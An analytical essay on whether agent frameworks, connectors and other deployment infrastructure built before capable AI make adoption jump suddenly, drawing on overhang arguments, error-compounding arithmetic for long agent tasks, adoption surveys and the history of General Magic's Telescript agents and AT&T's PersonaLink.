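# Deployment infrastructure built before AI can use it, and whether it makes new capability spread suddenly

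## What it means to build tools before the AI that can use them

A language model takes in text and returns text. To book a flight or repair a program, it also needs things such as software that carries out its instructions and accounts with permission to act. Developers can build these before any model is good enough to use them well, and some did in the spring of 2023. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, programmers published AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs that let the model write prompts for itself in a loop so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. According to *The Agency Overhang*, an essay from that spring, people were building such programs to accept any base model. One reader who had tested AutoGPT and looked through its code commented that it would become a very good planner with some small refinements and a model able to hold a few times more text.

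Suppose people already have a program, and then they start using it with a better model. Use might then jump within weeks, or it might keep growing at the pace models improve. The difference matters to anyone who releases models, because a sudden jump leaves little time to notice what is going wrong.

### The terms

Capability means what a model can do reliably enough for a given use. A model that files an expense claim correctly four times in five can do the task, but it may still be too unreliable for an accounts department to use. Deployment infrastructure is everything a use needs besides the model, such as tools, devices, networks, accounts and permissions. Some of it is software made for AI, such as connectors and agent frameworks. A connector is a standard link between a model and an outside program or data source, and some connectors follow a shared format called the Model Context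 Protocol. An agent framework, such as AutoGPT, runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and keeps track of its work. The result is an agent, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages.

Diffusion is the spread of actual use, as distinct from the release of a model or product. A company can switch on a new model for every customer overnight and see no diffusion for months. When a use lacks only one requirement, that requirement is the last missing part, and the use becomes possible once it is met. If the commenter was right, the last missing part for AutoGPT in 2023 was a better model. For a hospital that already trusts a model but has not connected it to its records, the last missing part is the connector.

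Capability and infrastructure are hard to separate in practice, because a good framework gets more out of the same model. The testing organisation METR picks a framework for each new model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before running the full set of tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) uses the term "unhobbling" for such gains, where tools and frameworks unlock abilities that a model already has. So a capability level always describes a model together with some reasonable framework.

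### What people have meant by "overhang"

An overhang is a stock of one input that lies unused until another input arrives. In AI forecasting, the word first referred to computers. A contributor to the forum discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* recalled that Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014) when asking whether the transition to superhuman AI would be abrupt or gradual. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably a great many. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare.

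Writers have since used "overhang" for other kinds of surplus. In 2023, "agency overhang" meant a surplus of quick thinking over the ability to carry out long plans. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*, from January 2026, uses the term for the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary people do with them. A month later, Anthropic wrote of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. In both companies' usage, capability is ahead of people and their tools. Li (2026), in a note for the US Federal Reserve, used "capital overhang" for something closer to the reverse, the overinvestment that accompanied past technology booms such as the canals and railroads of the nineteenth century. AutoGPT fits better with Li's usage, because the tool was built before the AI that could use it.

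The word "overhang" suggests that a stock, once released, gets used up in a rush. There is little historical evidence for this. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technical progress, looking for cases in which an outside event halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly. The best match was the land speed record. It did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963, when a car with a jet engine, a product of wartime aviation, broke it and began two years of very rapid gains. Fibre-optic cable followed a similar curve, but for a reason internal to the technology. Most new generations of cable needed one significant change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought faster improvement. Neither case concerns how the public takes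 up a product, so they are limited evidence about diffusion. The cable case does show that progress comes later, and is then faster, when several parts are missing at once.

### A test for sudden spread

Fast growth is common in AI and is weak evidence of a leap. Diffusion counts as sudden when monthly percentage growth in use at least doubles within six months and the increase lasts. A product whose use grows 10% every month multiplies nearly tenfold in two years but fails this test, because its growth rate never rises. A product that goes from 3% a month to 7% within six months, and stays there, passes. The test requires a change in rate because anyone with the past figures can forecast steady growth, however steep, but would be surprised by a break from it.

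The working time of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose steeply but without a sudden jump. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The longest stretches, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, or by nearly a fifth each month. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps. This example measures the length of work, not the number of users, so it doesn't establish how use of coding agents as a whole has grown. Anthropic also reports that the user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. That may have been a sudden jump, but we would need figures for the preceding months to tell.

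A surge in use driven by curiosity does not count if it fades after a few weeks, since the break has to last. A new product has no earlier rate to compare against, and its percentage growth looks very high in the first months because it starts near zero. The fair comparison is with whatever people used for the same job before.

### A model with two requirements

Each use needs a certain level of capability and a finished integration, meaning the work of fitting tools, connectors and permissions to that use. It becomes possible when the later of the two arrives:

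date a use opens = the later of (date capability suffices, date integration is ready)

Take the case in which the integrations come first. Every tool stands ready, so each use opens on the day the model becomes good enough for it, and the pace depends on two quantities:

new uses per month = uses per point of capability × points of capability gained per month

Suppose 600 uses of AI require capability levels spread evenly over a range of 4 points, or 150 uses per point. The points can be on any scale on which models improve. If capability rises 2 points a month, 300 uses become possible each month, and all 600 are possible after two months.

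If capability comes first instead, the AI is already good enough for all 600 uses before anyone has built an integration. If teams finish 25 integrations a month, they need 24 months, and the average use waits about a year. A better AI doesn't shorten that wait. A shared connector, one standard link that serves every use in the backlog, could shorten it by making all the remaining uses available on the day it ships. If it ships in month 12, when teams have finished half the work by hand, the other 300 uses become available at once. When capability rises steadily, the largest one-day jump in available uses in this example therefore comes when the tools are late, because a backlog has to build up before a connector can clear it.

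Suppose 1,000 other uses are already running and their number grows by 5%, or 50, a month. With the tools in place, the first month of the cluster adds 350 uses, or 35%, far above the test's 10% threshold. Without the tools, hand-built integrations bring the monthly addition to only 75, or 7.5%. The first burst ends after two months, and whether the break lasts then depends on how quickly people adopt the newly possible uses, which can be slow. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Both groups had the same permissions available, but trust took longer to develop.

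The pace of capability growth also varies. METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. A forum analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that this horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. If each doubling of task length counts as one point, and uses are spread evenly along that scale, the change from threefold to tenfold growth slightly more than doubles the number of uses that become possible each month, even with the same tools. Capability also reaches users in separate releases, and a single release that gains 4 points would make all 600 prepared uses possible on one day. So if ready tools keep diffusion tied to the pace of capability, diffusion will be gradual only if the gains between releases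 are small.

### Why many uses might open together

The example put 600 uses within 4 points. A reason to expect such crowding is the way errors compound in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. A task of 100 steps then succeeds 0.6% of the time at 95% reliability per step, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to give the longest task a model can finish with a chosen success rate *s*:

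*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has even odds of completing about 14 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Gains that look trivial on a test of single steps therefore greatly increase the length of work a model can take on.

If a company hands a job to an AI only when it will succeed nine times in ten, a 50-step job requires about 99.79% reliability per step, and a 200-step job requires about 99.95%. The thresholds for all jobs between those lengths fall within less than a fifth of a percentage point, so a small gain in per-step reliability is enough to make all of them possible.

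They are less tightly packed in time. Going from 99.79% to 99.95% means making a quarter as many mistakes, which by the same formula means a fourfold increase in the time horizon. That takes about seven months if the horizon grows tenfold a year, and about fifteen at the older pace. Raising the success rate on a single 100-step task from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step roughly 22-fold, which takes sixteen months at the fast pace and nearly three years at the slow one. So compounding alone does not make many uses practical in the same month. That happens only if many of them need about the same reliability, or if one release improves reliability a lot.

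### How well the arithmetic holds

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues adopted these assumptions only for illustration, and studies from 2025 and 2026 show that each fails in some setting.

Agents correct some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents working in browsers and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps, although in one set of web tasks they corrected only 66 of 201. If an agent corrected half its errors, regardless of where they occurred in the task, its chances of completing a 100-step task would change as follows.

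| Reliability per step | Success, no repair | Success, half of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% |

Repair helps most in the middle of the range, and it makes long tasks possible earlier than the plain formula predicts. Agents could do much more of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI annotator read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A sample of failures cannot show how often agents recover, but it does suggest a possible remedy. An independent checker that read the unused evidence would have had grounds to flag most of these errors. Such a checker is deployment infrastructure, and developers can build it without waiting for a better model.

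Earlier errors also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running sum, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted false answers in the history, later accuracy fell further as the share of false answers rose. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, carried out 432. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that the compounding formula described the decline better than two rival curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long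 runs to 0.44 in the last. The models Mittal tested were mostly small or old, so the drop is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

A longer assignment can make even its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave an open model chains of simple calculations and compared its performance on the same first 24 steps in a chain of 24 and a chain of 48. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. The effect of task length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, scored ten open models on how much of each task they completed. As tasks grew from five minutes of human work to more than two hours, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from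 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve. In that curve, a number *k* describes how the risk changes during a task. A value of 1 means the risk is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Every AI model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, so agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life rule implies, and worse on short ones. For a model with a ten-hour horizon, the longest task it completes 99% of the time would be about nine minutes if risk were constant, but about half a minute if *k* were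 0.6. Much useful work depends on these 99% figures, but Ord calls them "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, since measuring them would take many more and much shorter tasks.

Zhao disputes what the revised curve means. The risk of failure can appear to decline in the totals even if it is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. METR's results show this variation in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

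Both sides of the dispute accept that uses of the same length do not all become possible at the same level of capability, and for diffusion this matters more than the dispute itself. With *k* at 0.6, raising average success at a given length from 10% to 90% takes a 170-fold increase in the horizon, compared with 22-fold under the constant-risk formula. That is a good reason to doubt that hundreds of unrelated uses will become possible in the same two months. Uses seem more likely to become possible close together within one kind of work, where tasks are similar in difficulty as well as length.

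### What early tools change

When tools are ready in advance, new uses arrive steadily if the model becomes able to handle them gradually, and in a burst if it becomes able to handle many at once. In both cases, building early removes the delay between capability and use. The 600 uses in the example are no longer delayed by a year on average. Each becomes available as soon as the model can handle it, which leaves correspondingly less time to study the model before people depend on it. But no backlog of unused capability builds up for a later connector to release. If only half the integrations are prepared, 300 uses become available with the model, and the other 300 form a backlog that takes another year to clear by hand, or a day if somebody ships a shared connector.

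The model assumes that tools built in advance will fit the AI that eventually arrives. But developers have to guess what that AI will be good at and what help it will still need. Where they guess wrong, they have to rebuild the integration, which brings back the delay.

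## Three predictions about how AI will spread

How much infrastructure is worth building in advance depends on which part of it will be missing longest. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, worried that this would be agent software, because hardly anyone was investing in it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that an AI able to work like a remote employee would arrive before companies had finished adapting to weaker models, and that the value companies get from AI would then jump. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that organisations change too slowly for any advance in capability to have sudden effects.

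### Agent software as dry tinder

Christiano noted that developers were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and if agent software matters a lot to what AI can do, easy improvements would pile up untried. Once agents became valuable enough to attract large investments, developers would find these improvements quickly, and AI would improve abruptly. Christiano called neglected agent work "dry tinder". Building agents early uses up some of the easy improvements while models are still weak, which leaves fewer for later.

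Christiano guessed that using better agents to speed up AI progress by one day in 2023 would slow later progress by about half a day, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. The later slowdown is larger in neglected fields, because investment in them can still grow quickly. In fields that already attract heavy investment, Christiano expected the figure to be negative, meaning that later progress would speed up too.

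Getting back half a day for each day lost is a bad bargain if all days are worth the same. But Christiano thought that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, since more people will be working on the risks and they will be able to study failures closer to the ones that matter. With the value of a day in 2023 set at 1, the trade comes to:

net gain = (days returned × value of a later day) − 1

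If half a day is returned and a later day is worth twice as much, the net effect is zero. At that value, Christiano's range of refunds gives results from a loss of 1 to a gain of 0.8. If a later day is worth four times as much, half a day returned gives a gain of 1. Small changes in these two guesses can therefore change whether early work on agents helps or harms. Christiano reported being ambivalent but tentatively guessed that it helps, partly because an agent that works in steps people can read seemed safer than a larger model that does everything internally. Even so, Christiano was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety.

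In the scenario Christiano feared, good models arrive before the agent software. If developers build that software early, use will follow the pace of the models, including any sudden gains. Christiano was writing about the pace of AI progress, however, so his argument extends to diffusion only if people adopt agents about as fast as the agents improve.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that developers would soon stop building agents this way. He said that AutoGPT did not work and that he knew of hardly any task on which splitting the job among sub-processes did better than a good prompt. He thought the fastest route to capable agents was to train the whole system on complicated tasks and reward it for results. A model trained this way would learn to plan for itself and would not need a framework to do it. Early work on frameworks would then use up few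 of the gains that matter later, and Christiano's refund would shrink towards zero.

Another commenter cited Voyager in reply, a program that let a language model play Minecraft by writing code. Its developers removed parts of the framework one at a time and found that they mattered. The commenter added that training is expensive, so somebody will often get a clumsy framework working first. Christiano guessed that training on whole tasks would make only a small difference.

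Habryka was closer on that point. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) describes the key innovation in OpenAI's o3 as training that taught the model to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. Earlier models had mostly relied on prompts for this. But o3 still needed a search engine to query and a place to run its code. Training can replace the part of a framework that plans, while tools, accounts and permissions have to come from outside the model, so Christiano's argument holds up better for them than for planning loops. Christiano also expected detailed work on particular products to usually matter more than general frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangChain, which had become popular before they worked.

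### A boom after slow integration

Christiano wanted to know what happens if people do this work early. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that companies will not finish it in time. In Situational Awareness, he considers the models that come between the chatbots of 2024 and a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do a remote worker's whole job. Before a company earns much from these intermediate models, its employees have to change how they work and build software around them. A drop-in remote worker would need far less of this. It would learn about the company from its documents and messages, as a new employee does. It would work on a project for weeks and use a computer as its colleagues do, joining video calls, sending emails and opening the same programs.

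Aschenbrenner also assumes that developers may build the drop-in worker before companies can integrate the intermediate models. Much of the value of those models would then still be unrealized when the worker arrived, and companies would gain it all in a short time. He calls this a "sonic boom".

The jump happens because companies have not built the infrastructure. In the example of the 600 uses, a drop-in worker that needs no integration would clear the backlog at once, as the shared connector did. If the teams had finished 50 integrations a month instead of 25, they would have had no backlog after a year, and the same worker would add no new uses, though it might do the existing ones better. So Aschenbrenner and Christiano largely agree that neglected integration leads to a jump, but they differ on whether anyone will do enough integration beforehand.

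The boom also depends on infrastructure that companies built long ago for people. Email, shared folders and video calls already connect remote employees to their jobs, and would do the same for an AI that could use them equally well. In Aschenbrenner's account, the last missing part is therefore the capability to work through tools made for humans.

Aschenbrenner says only that the boom is plausible and that the jump could be "somewhat discontinuous". He accepts that regulation or social choices could slow AI in medicine and law, but treats this as a minor obstacle because models that automate AI research could go on to remove the remaining bottlenecks. This overlooks the need for trust, which has little to do with research. A new employee gets an account on the first day, but a manager decides when to trust that person with customer records or the company's money. Even if an AI needed no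 technical integration, managers would still have to make those decisions before it could do such work.

### Organisations as the slowest part

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new method affects the economy only after developers have turned it into products and people have put those products to use. Users have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. If the slowest stage sets the pace, no level of capability can produce a sudden effect. As evidence, they cite electricity, computing and the internet, which each took decades to spread through the economy.

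*AGI is not a milestone* applies the argument to artificial general intelligence, which most definitions describe as an AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the announcement of such a system would change nothing immediately for businesses or policymakers, because useful products will reach different occupations at very different times. They are "extremely skeptical" of drop-in replacements that would let a company skip careful testing and integration. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is what its surroundings allow it to do. Even a very capable AI has little power if people grant it few permissions.

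In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said integration is hard to skip because an AI can often learn to handle a job's unusual cases only by doing the real work inside real organisations, which takes time. Cotra asked whether skills might instead transfer from areas where training data is easy to collect. Much of the dispute over the drop-in worker depends on the answer. An AI could start a job already competent if skills transfer well, but otherwise every employer would have to wait while it learns on the job. Narayanan said a fairly general personal assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

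Software is the hardest case for their view, because programmers took up AI so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call adoption there "exceptionally rapid" but deny that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of capability. Programmers decide what to build, build it and deliver it, and AI mainly speeds up the building. New York began asking companies that file layoff notices whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none said yes. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

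If the companies answered honestly, these figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs, but they are weak evidence about diffusion. A firm can hand half its programming to agents without dismissing anyone, and the essay cites research finding that AI reduces employment by slowing hiring. Use of AI could therefore rise suddenly while employment changes slowly. The six-month test from the previous section measures use, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even when a case passes it.

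Kapoor and Narayanan make one exception, for AI that speeds up the research that improves AI. They wrote in 2025 that such recursive self-improvement might cause some discontinuities in impact, even if wide diffusion stayed slow. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework, but only until such a discontinuity occurs. Most recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation. On this view, the last missing part is each organisation's own adaptation. Since organisations finish adapting at different times, total use would rise gradually even if each of them switched over in a day.

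### Many users, few hours

The number of people who have tried AI has grown very fast. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that about 39% used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached the same share three years after the first mass-market model.

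The comparison is not quite fair to the older technologies, because part of AI's quick start came from devices people had already bought for other reasons. A family in the early 1980s had to buy a computer, while most people who tried ChatGPT already owned a phone or laptop with an internet connection. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the difference in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections limited internet use, and by the time prices fell and connections got faster, people had had years to learn. A new AI capability reaches everyone's device at once, which Kapoor and Narayanan concede has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

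They put less weight on a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Many of those users were curious about a widely discussed product. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users, which is growth of about 6% a month.

People spend much less time using AI than the number of users suggests. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that they use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Medicine shows a similar gap. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI for something, which could be as simple as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

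By late 2026 more people were using AI, though most of them didn't use it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16%, or about three in ten of those users, used it daily. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and use at work was rising gradually. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that saw any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

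This is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but it also fits Aschenbrenner's prediction. The sonic boom he predicts requires a period in which companies have useful models but have not yet adapted to them, and profits would barely move during that period. The two predictions differ only about what happens once agents that need little integration are widely available. If Aschenbrenner is right, companies that did almost nothing with earlier models should then catch up within months.

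A jump in one industry can also be hard to see in national averages. The Census figure for computing and publishing firms was above 60%, and a sudden rise there would only slightly raise the figure for all businesses.

### What happened when ChatGPT began choosing the model

A change to ChatGPT in August 2025 offers more direct evidence, because it made an existing capability much easier to use. ChatGPT had offered reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, for almost a year. But users had to pick one from a menu, and fewer than 1% did so on any given day, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's guide. On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it presented as "one unified system" (Fortune, 2025). Users no longer had to choose a model, because software decided which questions needed longer reasoning.

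Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The subscribers' figures are better evidence about defaults than the free users' figures. According to Fortune, free users were getting a reasoning model for the first time, so their access and their default changed together. Subscribers could already choose reasoning models, and their daily use of them still more than tripled. Some of that increase may have come from curiosity about a new model or from better answers.

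People who expect AI to spread in jumps can take this as a small example. A capability had gone almost unused for most of a year, and then a change in product design brought it into use within days. Use rose suddenly because infrastructure, the last missing part, arrived well after the capability did.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead take the year of near-zero use as evidence that a capability achieves little without a good product, and they count GPT-5 as a success because OpenAI had worked on usability. They also consider access a poor measure of diffusion, because what matters is how long people use a tool and what they use it for. Even after the change, 93% of free users and 76% of subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day. Those who did may have been asking the same questions as before, with the software choosing a different model to answer them.

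Both readings are reasonable because one concerns the use of reasoning models, which rose abruptly, and the other concerns how people worked, which may hardly have changed. Altman's figures cover only the first three days, too short a period to show that the rise lasted, although Kapoor and Narayanan still described it as dramatic a month later. OpenAI has since given users back some of the choice. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced a button that lets free users ask for more reasoning and a slider that lets paying users set the amount. A developer can raise or lower the use of reasoning models overnight by changing a setting.

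### What the arguments predict for the seven cases

None of these writers made forecasts for all the cases in the next sections, so the predictions here extend their arguments. The historical cases are General Magic, a company that built software agents for a network that did not exist, and the fibre and 3G networks that telephone companies built before their main uses emerged. The recent cases are the agent frameworks of 2023, coding agents, cars sold with self-driving hardware, and automated hacking tools.

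If Christiano is right, use of infrastructure built early should grow steadily. Traffic on fibre and 3G networks should rise as useful services appear, and agent frameworks should gain users as models improve. If a network was available for years and its use then jumped, even though the services on it had improved only gradually, that would count against the argument. Habryka's objection separately implies that developers would abandon many of the 2023 agent frameworks once models learned to plan without them.

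Coding agents are the best test of Aschenbrenner's boom. Language models can already read and write a programmer's files, commands and automatic tests, so an agent can start work with little integration. Use should jump when agents can finish whole assignments, especially at companies that had made little use of earlier coding assistants. Self-driving cars could follow the same pattern if the software can handle ordinary roads, because an update could reach every suitable car already sold.

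Kapoor and Narayanan would expect the cars to spread slowly even then, because regulators have to approve them and somebody has to accept liability for crashes. They can accept that individual programmers adopt coding agents quickly, provided that companies take much longer to reorganise around them. General Magic fits their argument easily. They would say it lacked more than a network, since customers would still have had to learn what a software agent was for.

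The delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe offer the least reassurance about hacking. An attacker needs no regulator's approval and has no large staff to retrain, and the target is often already connected to the internet. Once the tools exist and a capable enough model is available, few of these delays would slow the attacker, but defenders would still face most of them because they work inside organisations.

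## General Magic's software agents for a network that did not exist

Marc Porat, Andy Hertzfeld and Bill Atkinson founded General Magic in May 1990. Hertzfeld and Atkinson had written much of the Macintosh's main software at Apple, and Porat had worked there on products to follow the personal computer. Apple kept a 10% stake, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. The founders wanted people to carry a small device everywhere and use it to send messages, shop and book travel. Programs would do much of this work on distant computers while the device was switched off. No public network could run such programs, so General Magic designed the software for one and looked for telephone companies to build the network.

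The company depended on much larger partners. Michael Slater's *General Magic Outlines Alliances, Product Plans* (1993) lists them as Apple, AT&T, Matsushita, Motorola, Philips and Sony in early 1993. By 1996 the partners' council had 16 members, including the main telephone companies of Japan, France and the Netherlands. By that autumn shareholders had invested $164.5 million and accumulated losses had reached $104.8 million, according to General Magic's third-quarter results.

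### The device, the language and the network

Magic Cap, the software on the device, showed a desk with a telephone, an address file and a calendar, and users tapped an object to use it. A hallway led to other rooms and out to a street called Downtown, where each building stood for a service. The first device, Sony's Magic Link, went on sale on September 28, 1994. Sony's launch documents (1994) list a price of $995, one megabyte of working memory and a telephone modem that ran at 2,400 bits a second.

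Telescript was a language for writing programs that could move from one computer to another while running. General Magic called these programs agents, but they followed rules that a programmer had written and contained no AI model. Jim White, who led the work on Telescript, explained in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) why it was worth moving them. Normally a user's computer sends a separate request for every step and waits for each answer. To delete *n* old files from a distant computer, it asks for a list and then asks for each deletion, so the number of messages is:

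messages = 2(*n* + 1)

Deleting 50 files this way takes 102 messages. With Telescript, the network carries only one message, the agent, which finds and deletes the old files once it reaches the distant computer. The saving is greatest on slow or expensive connections, the only kind handheld devices had.

White also saw a commercial advantage in agents. A customer of an online service such as America Online could not install a program on the service's computers. If a network accepted agents, outside developers could add services to it without the operator's approval, much as they already wrote software for personal computers.

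AT&T's PersonaLink was the first commercial network for Telescript agents. It opened on the day the Magic Link went on sale and cost $9.95 a month until the following March, according to AT&T's launch announcement (1994).

### How an agent would wait for a bargain

White's paper includes the code for an agent that waits for a price to fall. The user names a product and a maximum price. The agent carries both, along with a permit that can limit how long it runs and how much computation it uses. Before it leaves, it records the address of the user's device. It also restricts itself to 90% of its allowance and keeps the other 10% for the trip back.

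An instruction called *go* then packs up the program and sends it to the computer of a shop, which White calls a warehouse. The receiving computer checks which person or company the agent represents, and the agent cannot hide or falsify this. The agent's owner, the warehouse and the operator of that part of the network can each set a permit, and the agent may do only what all three allow. In White's example, the warehouse lets visiting agents read its catalogue but not edit it, so a customer's agent cannot lower the price.

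If the product is too expensive, the agent waits at the warehouse. The warehouse cuts every price by 5% on the first of each month and notifies the waiting agents. Suppose the product costs $100 and the user will pay at most $91. The agent stays when the price drops to $95 and leaves a month later, when the price reaches $90.25. It brings back that price, or a record of what went wrong if the warehouse does not stock the product or the agent's allowance runs out. The user's device needs to connect only twice, once to send the agent and once to receive it.

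This agent only reports a price, but White also described one that could buy things. It would send a theatre's seating plan back to the user, book the chosen seats, and then move to a florist's computer to order roses for the day of the show. The sellers would bill the user.

### What subscribers could actually do

When PersonaLink opened, its agents mostly handled mail and could not shop. They could, for example, discard messages on a certain subject or forward them to a pager. When a subscriber typed another subscriber's name, an agent searched AT&T's directory, delivered the message and brought back the full address. Agents could also install software on a Magic Link, but they asked the owner's permission before running. *AT&T PersonaLink Delivers Some Magic* (1994), in the trade journal Pen-Based Computing, describes installing a handwriting program this way.

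AT&T promised that agents would later watch share prices and book travel. Sony had built access to America Online into the Magic Link, so owners could already look up share prices themselves.

AT&T planned to open an electronic shopping centre in late 1994, starting with four shops that sold flowers, computer goods, software and gifts, and collections of news articles. But AT&T's user guide for PersonaLink (1994) describes customers doing the shopping themselves. They plugged the device into a telephone line and waited about 30 minutes for the first download, because the modem could move only about half a megabyte in that time. They then browsed drawings of shops and tapped the items they wanted, at 12 cents a minute. A "personal shopping assistant" offered help and announced promotions, but it did not compare prices for them. The service required long, expensive connections, even though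 Telescript's main attraction was avoiding them.

Agents also had almost no other network to travel to. PersonaLink was still the only commercial online service using Telescript in April 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). When the Dutch telephone company bought a licence, General Magic (1996) reported that France Telecom had announced a trial and that a Japanese venture was preparing one for 5,000 users. PersonaLink subscribers could exchange e-mail with people on the internet, but the gateway let through only typed text, so agents could not cross it and subscribers could not use it to browse the web.

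Motorola's Envoy, the second device, connected by radio, so it did not need a telephone line. It cost $1,500, and IEEE Spectrum reports that monthly data fees could reach $400 or more.

### Fifteen thousand devices

General Magic told investors in its share prospectus that PersonaLink consisted mainly of e-mail and that sales of the first devices "will not be significant", as Slater reported in *General Magic Reveals RISC Strategy* (1995). The company hoped to raise $52 million and did not expect a profit before 1997. Hertzfeld later said that they had hoped to sell 100,000 of the first Sony devices but sold about 15,000, according to *Sony Magic Link*, a history of the device on oldcomputers.net.

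If all those buyers had subscribed to PersonaLink at the opening price, AT&T would have earned about $150,000 a month from subscriptions. A shop that wanted to receive agents had to pay programmers to build a Telescript catalogue, and those buyers were its only possible customers. Few shops did, so customers had little reason to buy the device.

PersonaLink fails the test for sudden diffusion, which requires a lasting rise in monthly growth. AT&T's announcements include no subscriber numbers, but device sales suggest the service never had many subscribers. Any early growth did not last, because AT&T closed the service on August 30, 1996, after 23 months.

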